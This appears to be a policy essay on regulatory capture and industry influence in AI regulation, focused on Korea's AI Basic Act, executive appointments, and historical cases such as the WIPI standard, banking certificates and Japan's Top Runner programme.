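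A company might hire a former official as a reward for leniency. It might equally want the official's knowledge, or a ministry might send someone to keep watch on a troubled firm. Researchers have mostly tested these explanations on banks, where records of board members and loans make comparison easier.

In *Did Amakudari Undermine the Effectiveness of Regulator Monitoring in Japan?* (2001), Akiyoshi Horiuchi and Katsutoshi Shimizu compared regional banks that had taken former finance ministry officials onto their boards with those that had not. The banks with former officials tended to have less capital and more bad loans, which supports the idea that the ministry was more lenient towards them.

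In *Monitoring the Monitors* (2002), Adrian van Rixtel and Wolter Hassink looked at how banks performed before retired officials joined their boards. They found that appointments tended to follow a decline in performance, as one would expect if the authorities were sending people to supervise weak banks. This complicates the earlier result, because banks that were already weak would probably have more bad loans later, whoever joined the board. Both findings could still be right if the ministry sent officials to troubled banks and then treated those banks leniently.

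Kent Calder's *Elites in an Equalizing Role* (1989) is more favourable to amakudari. It argues that smaller companies and those outside the main business groups relied more on former officials, who gave them access that larger rivals already had. On this view, amakudari could spread influence more evenly between firms, though regulators could still favour industry as a whole over the public.

These studies measure bank performance or hiring, not the wording of rules. A more direct test for AI would compare a ministry's drafts and inspections before and after a company hired one of the ministry's officials, and do the same for similar companies that hired none.

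A law passed in 2007 banned Japan's ministries from arranging jobs for their departing officials. Korea extended the period during which former senior officials need approval to take jobs related to their government work from two years to three after the Sewol ferry sank in April 2014, killing 304 people. The ferry companies' trade association had been responsible for checking the ship's safety before departure, and former maritime ministry officials had long led the association. These rules cover people leaving government, whereas Korea's recent AI appointments brought company executives into it.

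### Research on capture in AI policy

For an early study of the subject, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or too much emphasis on some goals over others.

Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 expert interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and information management in 9. Influence through the companies' high status and influence over the media each came up in 7. The study provides a useful list of channels to investigate, but its counts don't measure how often companies used them or whether they worked.

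Later work has looked more at who gets access to rule-making. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 percent of the 143 members of the European committee writing AI standards came from companies or consultancies. In April, it and the German group LobbyControl criticised the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice because the large model developers had their own workshops with the experts in charge, while other participants had fewer chances to speak.

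Privileged access to drafters is evidence of regulatory capture, but it is not enough to prove it. Companies had such access to the drafters of the European code, yet the final text requires measurable risk tiers, which California's law does not. To find out whether and how companies' access changed the text, a researcher would need to compare successive drafts with the companies' submissions.

In June 2023, *Time* magazine reported on a paper it had obtained, which OpenAI had sent to European officials the previous year. In it, OpenAI argued that the EU should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The later draft of the AI Act took that approach. The paper shows that OpenAI lobbied for this result, but not that its lobbying caused it, since other companies had lobbied for the same thing. Legislators also added separate duties for general-purpose models.

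*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes a legal argument rather than an empirical one. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape AI-specific laws because they have much to gain, while each member of the public has little to lose. He would therefore rely mainly on general law, such as liability for harm, fraud and breach of contract, so that companies have fewer special rules to influence. But courts usually award damages after harm has happened, which is a poor way to handle the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Dickinson also gives too little weight to Carpenter and Moss's point that a weakly captured rule can be better than none.

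### Company executives in Korea's government

President Lee Jae-myung appointed Ha Jung-woo, head of Naver's AI Innovation Center, as the first presidential secretary for AI on 15 June 2025. Eight days later he nominated Bae Kyung-hoon, president of LG AI Research, as science minister. Bae had also chaired the AI policy committee of Korea's software industry association and held several government advisory posts, according to a profile from BMBWF (2026), an Austrian ministry.

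In June 2026 Lee nominated Han Seong-sook, the minister for small businesses and a former chief executive of Naver, as prime minister. The National Assembly approved her on 30 June with 166 votes in favour and one invalid ballot, while the main opposition party boycotted the vote, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean National Assembly approves Han Seong-sook as new PM* (2026). She was in office by late July, according to Ventura's *Former Tech CEO Named as South Korea's 2nd Female PM* (2026).

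Ha left the presidential office in April 2026 to run for parliament and lost. He then returned as vice-chair of the presidential council on AI strategy, a minister-level post. According to *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* (Jang [장], 2026), the council sets long-term strategy, the presidential office coordinates ministries and MSIT carries out policy. Former executives of two large AI developers therefore hold senior posts in both strategy and enforcement.

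Lee and Yoon (2026) point out in *The 'Naver Group' Emerges as the Core of the National AI Strategy* that earlier governments mostly hired people from internet companies to handle communications, whereas the new appointees design and run central policies. The appointees also include the culture minister, Choi Hwi-young, another former Naver executive, who oversees content and platform policy.

Supporters say that Korea had few alternatives. In *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership* (Ahn Sung-mi, 2025), Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, says that only "a handful of people" in Korea could handle an advanced model from start to finish, and that Bae was one of them. This is a good argument for hiring Bae and Ha, since a ministry without such people would depend even more on what companies told it. It is a weaker argument for choosing a prime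 minister. Ahn Jeong-sang, an adjunct professor at Chung-Ang University, told Lee and Yoon that the job calls more for coordinating ministries than for expertise in one field, and that the government should consult a wider range of experts.

### Shares, recusal and the Upstage dispute

Korea's Public Service Ethics Act requires senior officials to sell work-related shares worth more than a set amount or put them in a blind trust. Before her confirmation, Han declared assets of 25.3 billion won and planned to sell all her foreign shares, worth about 2 billion won, according to Kim Hee-sun (김, 2026) in *한성숙 총리 후보자, 재산 253억 신고…해외주식 20억원 전량 처분 예정*.

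The most serious allegation concerns Ha and the start-up Upstage, which MSIT chose for its national AI model competition in August 2025. *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy* (Jun, 2026) reports that Ha became an adviser to the company in 2021 with Naver's approval and received shares that would vest over six years. After he entered government, he returned 4,444 unvested shares to Upstage's chief executive for 100 won each, or about $300 in total, and put the other 5,556 in a blind trust.

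Upstage said that Ha's return of shares followed the shareholder agreement and the ethics law. Hong Jong-ki, a lawyer close to the politician who defeated Ha in the parliamentary election, suspected that the chief executive might be holding the shares for Ha until he left office. The shares reportedly traded privately for tens of thousands of won each. But start-ups commonly take back unearned shares at a nominal price, and there is no public evidence of a secret agreement. In June 2026 the chief executive said that Ha no longer held any shares (안, 2026, *'美 미토스 사태'가 낳은 교훈⋯업스테이지 대표 "정부 지원 10배 늘려야"*).

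Upstage also raised 560 billion won in investment. Jun attributes all of it to the state-backed National Growth Fund, but Pressian's *野, 하정우-업스테이지 특혜 의혹 제기…정부 "영향력 없었다"* (2026) reports that 130 billion came from the fund and 430 billion from private investors. If this is right, more than three-quarters of the money was private, though those investors may still have valued Upstage's place in the government programme.

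At a parliamentary hearing on 10 November, an opposition member questioned whether Upstage's selection had been fair. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung replied that experts had evaluated the companies and that Ha had no influence on the result. His ministry ran the competition, so his denial is not independent evidence. But the allegation falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test, because a financial connection and a favourable decision do not show that Upstage used the connection to obtain the decision.

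Recusal could have prevented some of this suspicion. Korea's conflict-of-interest law, in force since 2022, generally requires officials to report a connection with a recent employer and step aside from decisions such as awarding subsidies. Public accounts show no sign that Ha or Bae stepped aside from the competition. But the law makes an exception for passing or amending laws and presidential decrees that apply to the general public. An official might therefore have to step aside when the ministry gives chips to a former employer, but not when the government writes the decree that determines whether that employer's models need safety checks.

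### Decisions that could show capture

MSIT eliminated Naver from the competition in January 2026, when Ha, formerly of Naver, was the president's AI secretary. This is evidence against simple favouritism. LG's survival under Bae, the minister who previously led LG's AI research, is more ambiguous because LG came last on the international benchmark in the second round. But LG had led the first round, and the rules, set before anyone knew the results, gave most of the weight to the other scores.

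Neither decision concerns safety regulation, and the drafting record for the Act's safety provision, Article 32, shows no text taken from Naver or LG. MSIT's suspension of fines and investigations, which took effect under Bae, is more relevant. It helps companies, and business groups wanted it. But pressure for a delay came before the appointments. In April 2025 Hwang Jung-a, a member of parliament for the now-governing party, proposed postponing the AI Basic Act's regulatory provisions for three years. The suspension meets at most part of the test, and no public evidence shows that an official's company background caused it.

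The evidence of a shared outlook is better. At a seminar in July 2024, while still at Naver, Ha called for a basic law on AI and said that if it took too long, parliament should quickly pass a separate law to promote the industry (The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*). When he first entered government, people in the industry hoped his appointment would give companies' views more weight (The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration*). After joining the strategy council in 2026, he promised to "remove obstacles facing the industry", such as slow approvals for data centres (The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

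These views could lead Ha to underestimate the case for strict safety rules, but they are also the policy of Lee, an elected president who promised to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Lee may have chosen Ha because they already agreed. As Kwak found, it is hard to separate cultural capture from ideology, and that is true here.

Ha's council now has a direct role in legislation. On 6 November 2026 it adopted a framework for making other AI laws consistent with the AI Basic Act. Cho (조) reports that members of the current parliament have introduced 477 AI-related bills, at more than four times the previous parliament's monthly rate. If the council used the framework to block stricter safety bills, researchers could compare its objections with those that Naver and other companies had submitted. Researchers could also test for capture by examining MSIT's decision on whether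 to extend the suspension of fines and investigations beyond January 2027, especially if its staff recommend ending the suspension and ministers overrule them after meeting companies.

### Promoting and regulating in one ministry

Capture is particularly hard to detect at MSIT because the ministry's legal duties include helping the industry. The AI Basic Act is meant to protect people's rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness. If MSIT weakens a safety rule, it can say that it is promoting competitiveness, and a critic who uses the statute to define the public interest cannot easily prove otherwise.

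The ministry already leaned towards promoting AI before the recent appointments. At the same 2024 seminar, its director of AI policy said that the planned safety institute would provide technical support for safety and "will not be a regulatory agency". Replacing Bae and Ha with career officials would therefore not remove the conflict.

Governments have dealt with the same conflict in nuclear power by separating promotion from regulation. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission, which did both, under a law passed in 1974. In October 2011, Korea moved nuclear safety from its science ministry, a predecessor of MSIT, to a separate commission. Korea therefore has its own precedent for not letting a science ministry regulate a technology it promotes.

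A separate AI regulator would compete with companies and MSIT for the same few specialists. If it had independent commissioners but no engineers, it could become more dependent on developers. Japan reduced this problem in nuclear regulation by moving an existing technical organisation into the regulator. Korea could do something similar with its AI safety institute, which is part of ETRI, a research institute supervised by MSIT.

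A smaller reform would leave MSIT in charge of promotion and most AI rules but let a separate body choose safety tests, open investigations and publish the results. MSIT could still argue that a delay would harm the industry, but it would have to do so in public and against evidence it did not control.

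## Effects on foreign firms and small entrants

A rule can favour an incumbent even if no company has influenced the officials who wrote it, because the same requirement costs some firms far more than others. This is more likely when a regulator copies one firm's framework, since that firm already complies. In two well-documented cases, Korea's national technical standards for mobile phones and online banking kept competitors out. Foreign industry groups say the AI Basic Act could also put their members at a disadvantage.

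### How a rule can burden newcomers

Some compliance costs, such as legal advice, a risk management plan and a system for recording incidents, are much the same for every company. Suppose these cost 1 billion won a year. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a firm with revenue of 10 trillion won, roughly Naver's revenue in 2024, but 5 percent for a start-up with revenue of 20 billion won. If the start-up would otherwise have made a 5 percent profit, it would only break even.

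Other costs grow with the business, which narrows the gap. If the larger firm ran 50 services and had to spend 1 billion won on each, it would spend 0.5 percent of its revenue, still a tenth of the start-up's share.

A requirement can also favor the incumbent by matching its existing systems. If a ministry made every developer copy Naver's internal consultation process, Naver would have to change very little, while a start-up with 15 employees would have to set up a committee, even if it already had a simpler check that worked just as well. A rule that prescribed one company's test questions, log format or software would have a similar effect.

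Requirements to test models locally and appoint a local representative mostly burden foreign firms. A developer that has tested its model in the United States may have to pay for the same test again in Korea, and may release the model there late or not at all. Some local tests are still worth the cost, because a model that refuses dangerous requests in English may answer them in Korean, and a foreign test might not reveal this.

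### Raising rivals' costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a dominant firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs rivals more, they will charge higher prices or sell less, and the dominant firm can then raise its own price. It gains if its price rises by more than its average cost does.

Suppose an incumbent has a million subscribers to its AI service and a new rule costs it 1 billion won a year. It breaks even if it charges each subscriber about 83 won more a month. If its rivals' higher prices let it charge 200 won more a month without losing customers, it takes in an extra 2.4 billion won a year and ends up 1.4 billion won better off.

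A firm can profit immediately from raising its rivals' costs, even if they all stay in the market, whereas selling below cost to drive them out loses money at once and pays off only if they leave.

A fixed compliance cost gives existing rivals little reason to change their prices, but it can stop new firms from entering or force out firms that cannot cover it. A cost that rises with the number of customers, such as having a person review the AI's decisions, pushes prices up directly.

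An incumbent's public support for strict rules therefore reveals little about its motives.

### The WIPI phone standard

In the early 2000s, Korea's three mobile carriers used different software to run downloaded games and other applications, so developers had to adapt their products for each carrier. In 2001 the carriers and several public bodies, including TTA and ETRI, began work on a common system, the Wireless Internet Platform for Interoperability (WIPI). They consulted handset makers and content companies, and TTA adopted the standard in May 2002.

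WIPI was a case of co-drafting. Lee and Oh's *The political economy of standards setting by newcomers* describes it as initiated by the government, but the carriers planned to use it whether or not the government required them to, according to RCR Wireless' *Korean carriers to support WIPI platform*. If so, companies could have had most of the benefits of a common platform without a mandate, and the mandate mainly restricted the alternatives.

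The Korean government originally wanted WIPI to be the only system for downloading content to phones, according to the United States Trade Representative's statement *Follows on Heels of Other High-Tech Victories in Asia*. This would have shut out BREW, a system from the American company Qualcomm with about seven million Korean users. Another American company, Sun Microsystems, had also complained to the trade representative. It withdrew its complaint in 2003, when it joined the project and the Korean developers adopted its Java technology, as eWeek's *Sun Selected for Korean Next-Gen Wireless Internet Platform* reports. Under a compromise between the two governments the following year, Korea could require carriers to use WIPI, but carriers could add other systems such as BREW, according to Converge Digest.

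The WIPI requirement took effect in 2005 and covered any phone that could use mobile data. Some foreign smartphones still reached Korea, including one from the Taiwanese company HTC in July 2008. But an official at KTF, the second-largest carrier, told Kim (*iPhone Pipe Dreams*, 2008) that Apple had no intention of making a phone with WIPI. KTF had helped to create WIPI, but now wanted the iPhone to help it compete with the market leader, SK Telecom. American officials were again calling the requirement a trade barrier. The telecommunications regulator decided in December 2008 to drop it from April 2009.

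Apple released the iPhone 3G, the first model that could work on Korean networks, in other countries in July 2008, but the iPhone did not go on sale in Korea until 28 November 2009. The WIPI requirement was an obstacle for about nine of those 16 months. For part of the remaining time, Apple lacked a permit that Korean law required for services using location data. The regulator eventually let Korean carriers obtain permission on Apple's behalf, according to Associated Press' *South Korea approves sale of Apple's iPhone* (2009). KT, which had by then absorbed KTF, also had to agree terms with Apple.

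Korea's WIPI rule protected Samsung and LG's position at home, where they dominated the market. International Business Times goes too far in crediting protective regulation for making them the world's second- and third-largest phone makers, because both sold most of their phones abroad, where the rule did not apply.

WIPI's intended public benefit was to save developers from rewriting their applications, not to improve security. That benefit shrank once Apple and Google offered developers platforms with customers worldwide.

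### Accredited certificates and online banking

Korea's system for online banking had a security purpose. In the 1990s the American government limited exported browsers to 40-bit encryption keys, and later to 56-bit keys. A Korean government agency responded in 1998 with SEED, an encryption method that used 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key would have to try 2^72 times as many as with a 56-bit key.

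In 1999 Korea introduced accredited certificates, digital identity documents that customers used to sign transactions. According to Standards University, an electronic signature had legal effect only if it used a certificate from an authority accredited in Korea, whereas the European Union's approach was more inclusive. By the end of 2000, twenty banks offered services based on the system.

Browsers did not support SEED, so customers had to install extra software. Banks and security companies wrote it for ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows. The government's technical rules and the banks' decisions gave Internet Explorer more than 90 percent of the Korean market, although the government had not chosen Microsoft's browser. The system also guaranteed business for Korean certificate authorities and security software companies. Other browser makers,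 some of them foreign, could not compete for customers who banked online.

*On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) found that the required software offered "at best a modest improvement" in security. The weakest point was where people kept the private key, the secret file needed to sign a transaction. In a 2008 government survey of 849 users, only 1.8 percent kept it on a hardware security device. The rest used a hard disk or removable storage such as a USB stick, where the key was only as safe as the password protecting it. About 63 percent used a password identical or similar to one they used elsewhere. In one case, two hackers recorded passwords as victims typed them, used them to obtain the keys and stole 450 million won from 86 accounts.

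Kim and colleagues also surveyed bank customers. Of 80 people who had used both Korean and foreign online banking, 70 percent preferred the foreign service. Of the 24 who preferred the Korean one, 14 said it was mainly because it felt more secure. The participants were volunteers, and a follow-up survey suggested that such volunteers were younger and better educated than most customers, so the percentages may not apply to Koreans in general. The evidence about stored keys and stolen passwords does not depend on these surveys.

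The United States relaxed its export limits in January 2000, which removed the original reason for a separate Korean system. Yet accredited certificates kept their special legal status until December 2020. The Korea Economic Institute's *Deregulation Reveals Power Imbalances* (2021) describes confusion after that status ended, because each online service could now choose which forms of identification to accept. The old system was inconvenient, but people could use one certificate in many places.

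The WIPI requirement lasted four years and the certificates' special status more than twenty, perhaps partly because they faced different opponents. WIPI obstructed a large Korean carrier and drew organised pressure from Washington, while the certificates placed a small burden on each of millions of bank customers.

In *Korea's Path to Digital Leadership*, Feigenbaum and Nelson (2024) report many other cases in which Korea used national standards to protect its home market. They also describe failures in Japan, where national technology standards isolated the domestic market and made the Japanese companies they were supposed to help less competitive abroad.

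Kim and colleagues recommend that regulators specify the result they want and leave the method to companies. A bank that must reimburse defrauded customers, for example, has good reason to find security measures that work. This approach would suit AI systems that cause limited and visible harm, such as wrongly rejecting loan applications, but not systems that could cause catastrophes no developer could pay for.

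### Foreign objections to Korea's AI rules

Three American organisations have published detailed objections to the AI Basic Act: BSA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). BSA's members include model developers such as OpenAI and Cohere, and companies such as Salesforce and Workday that build AI into business products. CCIA's members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. ITIF is a think tank that receives funding from technology companies.

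CCIA argues that Article 32's compute threshold would burden American companies but not their Korean and Chinese rivals, which might breach Korea's trade commitments. It cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considers as capable as models the rule would cover, but that took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirtieth of the threshold. The example is a good argument that compute is a poor measure of risk, but it is weaker evidence of discrimination, because the threshold is the same for every country's developers and Korea's state-funded programme may produce a model that crosses it. CCIA also concedes that the safety duties are not strict and match what companies already do voluntarily, so they should add little to a large laboratory's costs.

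ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) also rejects the compute threshold. It proposes that Korea's AI safety institute test systems after release and publish the results. This would give the state independent evidence about how AI performs in use, but could come too late for the most dangerous abilities.

The draft notice's rule on companies that substantially modify someone else's AI could affect smaller firms more. If the modified system meets Article 32's criteria, the company must assess even the risks from the original training, but BSA points out that it may not have access to the training data or test results. The original developer would have no duties under Article 32 if its own model did not meet the criteria.

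If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another company adds 6 × 10^24, the total passes 10^26 and the second company becomes responsible for everything after doing about 6 percent of the computing. This would rarely happen to a start-up, because the extra training would cost about $8 million if a chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

A start-up could more easily meet the tests by changing how a model is used. For example, a foreign model might exceed the compute threshold but pose no broad danger to life or rights. If a start-up adapted it for emergency medicine, with very little extra computing, the result would meet the test for serious effects. The draft notice does not define "substantial change", so the start-up could not be sure whether it had taken on the duties.

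BSA would make each company responsible only for the risks that its own changes create. This is fairer to the start-up, but if the original model fell below the threshold, nobody would have to assess the risks from its training. MSIT could close this gap by requiring the original developer to give the start-up its test results, although this requirement would fall on some of BSA's members.

CCIA wants the companies that deploy AI, rather than those that develop it, to be mainly responsible for transparency and for managing the risks of high-impact AI. Deployers know more about how people use their products. But many of CCIA's members develop models, and many Korean start-ups build products on models like theirs, so the change would move costs from large foreign companies to small Korean ones.

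CCIA and BSA also disagree about a provision in the draft decree. It treated a deployer as having met its high-impact duties if the developer had met them and the deployer had made no major change to the system. CCIA kept the provision in its proposed text. BSA asked MSIT to delete it, arguing that a developer cannot supervise a system on a deployer's behalf. BSA has the better safety argument, although the provision would save small deployers money.

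### Reporting deadlines and local representatives

BSA considers the draft notice's 24-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents too short. It also wants to replace the 15-day deadline for the final report with a duty to report as soon as practicable. To report within 24 hours, a start-up might have to take its only safety engineer away from fixing the problem, whereas a large laboratory is likely to have staff on call. But without a fixed deadline, MSIT would struggle to show that a report was late. A very short first report, with details to follow, would reduce the burden without delaying the warning.

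BSA also warns that a broad duty to report risks that turn into harm could lead companies to assess fewer risks. A list of specific harms that companies must report, whether or not they had predicted them, would remove that incentive.

Article 36 requires certain foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative. Under the September 2025 draft of the decree, a company had to do so if it met any of these conditions:

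- annual revenue above 1 trillion won;
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won;
- more than a million daily users in Korea, on average, over three months;
- an order to take corrective action after a serious safety incident.

The duty to appoint a local representative gives MSIT a way to reach foreign developers, which is especially useful during an incident. ITIF objects that the duty singles out foreign firms, but MSIT can already reach Korean developers at their own offices.

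BSA's criticism of the revenue conditions is more persuasive. Some count worldwide revenue, so a large company with only a few Korean customers could need a representative. Counting only Korean revenue would exempt such companies, while the conditions on users and incidents would still cover the companies that matter. BSA also wants the representative to serve only as a contact point, without legal liability. Removing that liability need not weaken enforcement, since the Act already treats a representative's violation as the foreign company's own.

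The Act's maximum fine is small, so some companies might find it cheaper to pay it than to comply, even after the grace period.

### The American government's position

The American government has been milder about the AI Basic Act than it was about WIPI. *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* (2025), from the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, called the law both an opportunity and a potential regulatory challenge for American companies, and encouraged them to send comments to MSIT.

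In a joint statement in November 2025, Korea and the United States also made a more general commitment to ensure that laws on digital services do not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The statement named network fees and rules for online platforms but did not mention the AI Basic Act. American officials could still use the commitment to challenge an AI rule, particularly one that matched a Korean company's framework and had no clear safety benefit.

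### What the rules cost Korean start-ups

Startup Alliance, a Korean organisation that supports start-ups, surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups shortly before the Act took effect. Only 2 percent had a plan for complying. Almost half said they did not know the law well and had not prepared. A similar share knew about the law but considered their preparations inadequate.

The survey shows that start-ups were unprepared, but not how much compliance would cost them or how many had duties under the Act. It also predates MSIT's final guidelines. Clearer guidance might have solved much of the problem without changing the duties.

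Article 32 should directly affect very few small developers. At the computing prices used above, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or roughly 200 billion won, which is ten years' revenue for the start-up in the earlier example. For now the rule probably applies mainly to foreign laboratories, and BSA can argue their case in MSIT's study group.

The Act's other duties have no such threshold. A start-up with ten employees must follow the rules for high-impact AI if it sells a system that screens job applicants. It needs a risk management plan, human oversight and user protection measures, and it must keep records for five years. If it is unsure whether its system counts as high-impact, it can ask MSIT. Under the draft decree, the ministry had 30 days to answer, or 60 in complex cases, and an appeal could add another 30. A start-up spending 300 million won a month could spend 900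 million before it got a final answer. CCIA proposed a faster procedure for clearly low-risk systems, which would help small Korean companies as much as foreign ones.

Article 17 of the Act also gives smaller companies priority in government support for AI, and Article 30 provides for administrative and financial help with their safety verification and certification. ITIF objects to the priority in Article 17 because it thinks larger companies are better placed to compete globally. But small companies bear proportionately higher compliance costs, which is a good reason to subsidise those costs even if the government treats all companies equally in its other support.

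A template can also help a small company. In the earlier example, if 200 million of the 1 billion won went on writing documents, a free template could save up to a fifth of the total. The company would still have to pay for testing, monitoring and staff, and a template based on a much larger firm's organisation might add to those costs.

### Which barriers improve safety

A costly requirement may be justified if it reduces a specific danger and no cheaper method would work as well. Korea's current and possible requirements differ widely in how well they meet that test.

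| Requirement | Who bears most of the burden | Safety benefit | Less costly version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First incident report within 24 hours | Firms without staff on call | MSIT can warn others while the danger continues | A very short first report |
| Domestic representative | Foreign firms with few Korean customers | MSIT can reach the company quickly | Count only Korean revenue and users |
| Full duties for a firm that modifies a model | Firms that build on others' models | Small if the firm cannot see the original test results | Limit its duties to its own changes and make the original developer share results |
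| Repeating a foreign safety test in Korea (possible rule) | Foreign developers | Small, unless the Korean test covers different risks | Accept the foreign result and test only what is specific to Korea |
| Copying the incumbent's internal procedures (possible rule) | The incumbent's competitors | None if other procedures work equally well | Set the required result and let firms choose the procedure |

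The Act does not currently require a Korean safety test for the largest models. If MSIT introduces one, it could build on CCIA's proposals that Korea accept both compliance with equivalent foreign transparency rules and impact assessments that follow recognised international standards. Accepting foreign safety tests as well would avoid duplicate work, but MSIT would need to see the full results, because a certificate alone would not show which dangers the evaluators had tested for.

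Requirements can also stay in force after the reason for them has gone. In 1999, SEED gave bank customers much stronger encryption than exported browsers did, but that advantage began to disappear the following year. If the rules had expired after three years unless the government renewed them, officials would have had to explain in 2002 why Korean banks still needed a separate system.

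## Jointly drafted standards that lasted

Japan's efficiency targets for appliances and vehicles expire every few years by design, unlike Korea's rules on banking certificates. The government has renewed them since 1998, with manufacturers on the drafting committees. Firms also helped write SEMI E187, a cybersecurity standard for chip-making equipment developed in Taiwan, and the ICH guidelines on medicines, which Japan, Europe and the United States began in 1990.

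A durable standard is tightened over time and stays in use after the firms that helped write it lose their dominance. E187 dates from 2022, so it is too new to meet that definition.

### Top Runner: targets from the best product on sale

Under Japan's Energy Conservation Law of 1979, officials set efficiency targets for refrigerators, air conditioners and passenger cars after asking manufacturers what improvements were possible. METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy acknowledges in *Top Runner Program* (2015) that this method left much to manufacturers' discretion and could save less energy than expected. Parliament revised the law in June 1998, after the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. From then on, officials started from the most efficient product on the market, the "top runner", and gave every manufacturer a few years to match or beat it on average.

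This change reduced the firms' advantage in knowing what improvements were possible. A refrigerator maker cannot credibly say that a level of efficiency is unachievable when a competitor already sells a refrigerator that achieves it.

A subcommittee of METI's energy advisory committee chooses the products, and a working group for each product drafts the target. *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS* (Siderius and Nakagami, 2012) lists the members as representatives of industry, universities, trade unions and consumer organisations. Agency officials run the secretariat. The working group publishes a provisional report for comment, the subcommittee approves the final version, and the government notifies the World Trade Organization so that other countries can respond. The process usually takes about a year and a half.

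The working group first decides how to measure efficiency, using an international or Japanese standard test if one exists. It then collects figures from manufacturers for every product on the market. Working groups have closed parts of their meetings to keep this data confidential, but competitors can buy the products and repeat the tests. In April 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted overstating the fuel economy of about 625,000 minicars. Nissan, which sold most of them under its own name, had found the discrepancy in its own tests.

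Suppose the best refrigerator of a certain size uses 400 kWh a year and its competitors use between 420 and 500. The working group chooses a target year three to ten years ahead and judges that technical progress will allow a further 4 percent saving by then. The target is:

400 × (1 − 0.04) = 384 kWh

In the target year, one maker sells 300,000 refrigerators that use 360 kWh and 100,000 that use 440. Its average is:

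(300,000 × 360 + 100,000 × 440) / 400,000 = 380 kWh

The maker passes, although a quarter of its refrigerators miss the target. If it had sold 250,000 of the better model and 150,000 of the worse, its average would have been 390 and it would have failed. The 4 percent in this example is realistic. According to the IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC* (2017), the 2010 target for small air conditioners was 3 to 4 percent better than the best models of 2005.

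Where energy use depends on size, the target is a formula. For televisions, permitted consumption rises with screen size, because a single limit for all sets between 15 and 21 inches would be based on the smallest and make the largest nearly impossible to produce.

The working group excludes some products from its search for the top runner, including custom-made models, models that a company sells below cost to improve its image, and models that rely on little-used technology with an uncertain future. Siderius and Nakagami add that a unique product using patented technology should not set the target. Otherwise competitors could be legally required to match a technology that the market leader has patented.

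Actual gains have mostly been much larger than the working groups expected, as figures from Kim (2025), in *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*, show:

| Product | Period | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicles | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.9% | 72.5% |
| Gas cooking appliances | 2002–2008 | 20.3% | 25.8% |
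| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Vending machines | 2005–2012 | 33.9% | 48.8% |
| Televisions | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |

Air conditioners fell short of expectations, although Kim's presentation describes every category as beating them. They had improved by 67.8 percent in the previous round, so the easiest savings may already have been made. The percentages are not all comparable, because the agency measures cars in kilometres per litre, and 48.8 percent more distance per litre means about 33 percent less fuel for the same distance.

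Siderius and Nakagami point out that makers may have met the targets easily because the targets were too lax. Evidence from desktop computers and refrigerators suggests the same. Every desktop model on the market met the 2005 target years early. Refrigerators' energy use fell by 55.2 percent between 1998 and 2004, or about 12.5 percent a year. The next target required a fall of 21 percent over five years, or about 4.6 percent a year, and makers achieved 10.6 percent a year. If the tests were comparable, the working group asked for far less than the industry had just done. But the first target may have caused part of the earlier fall, and improvements usually become harder.

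Neither the table nor the usual estimates of energy saved can separate the programme's effect from progress that would have happened anyway. bigEE, an information service on energy efficiency, credits Top Runner with a saving of 19 percent, or 27.1 TWh, by 2009, but assumes that products met their targets. Siderius and Nakagami estimate savings of 11 percent of household electricity in Japan and 16 percent under the comparable European scheme, which sets minimum standards. Top Runner has a good record of identifying improvements that makers can achieve, but the evidence that it made them improve faster is much weaker.

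APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* makes a related criticism. It argues that the programme rewards small improvements over innovative ones, and that the best product on sale may be a poor guide to what is technically possible. A regulator using this method can bring the rest of the industry up to the leader's level, but it learns little about how much better the leader could be.

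METI can make recommendations, publish the names of firms that miss a target, issue orders and impose fines of up to a million yen. *Japan's Top Runner Programme*, an undated policy profile, reports that METI had taken no enforcement action because firms had met their targets. Siderius and Nakagami doubt that the threat of bad publicity would work as well on foreign or little-known brands. Energy labels, government purchasing rules and tax reductions for efficient cars also gave makers reasons to beat the targets. Without such rewards, a maker might hold back its most efficient model to keep the next target low.

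A new review begins as the target year approaches, or earlier if makers have already reached the target. The average gap between setting a target and the target year is 5.6 years. The programme has grown from 11 products to 32 and now includes windows and insulation.

### SEMI E187: a large buyer and its suppliers

On 3 August 2018, a virus spread through TSMC's factories in Taiwan after someone made a mistake installing software for a new machine and the machine joined the company's network. TSMC (2018) first estimated the cost at 3 percent of that quarter's revenue. Its finance chief later put it at about 2 percent and said the company had made up three-quarters of the affected shipments by the end of the quarter (TSMC, 2018).

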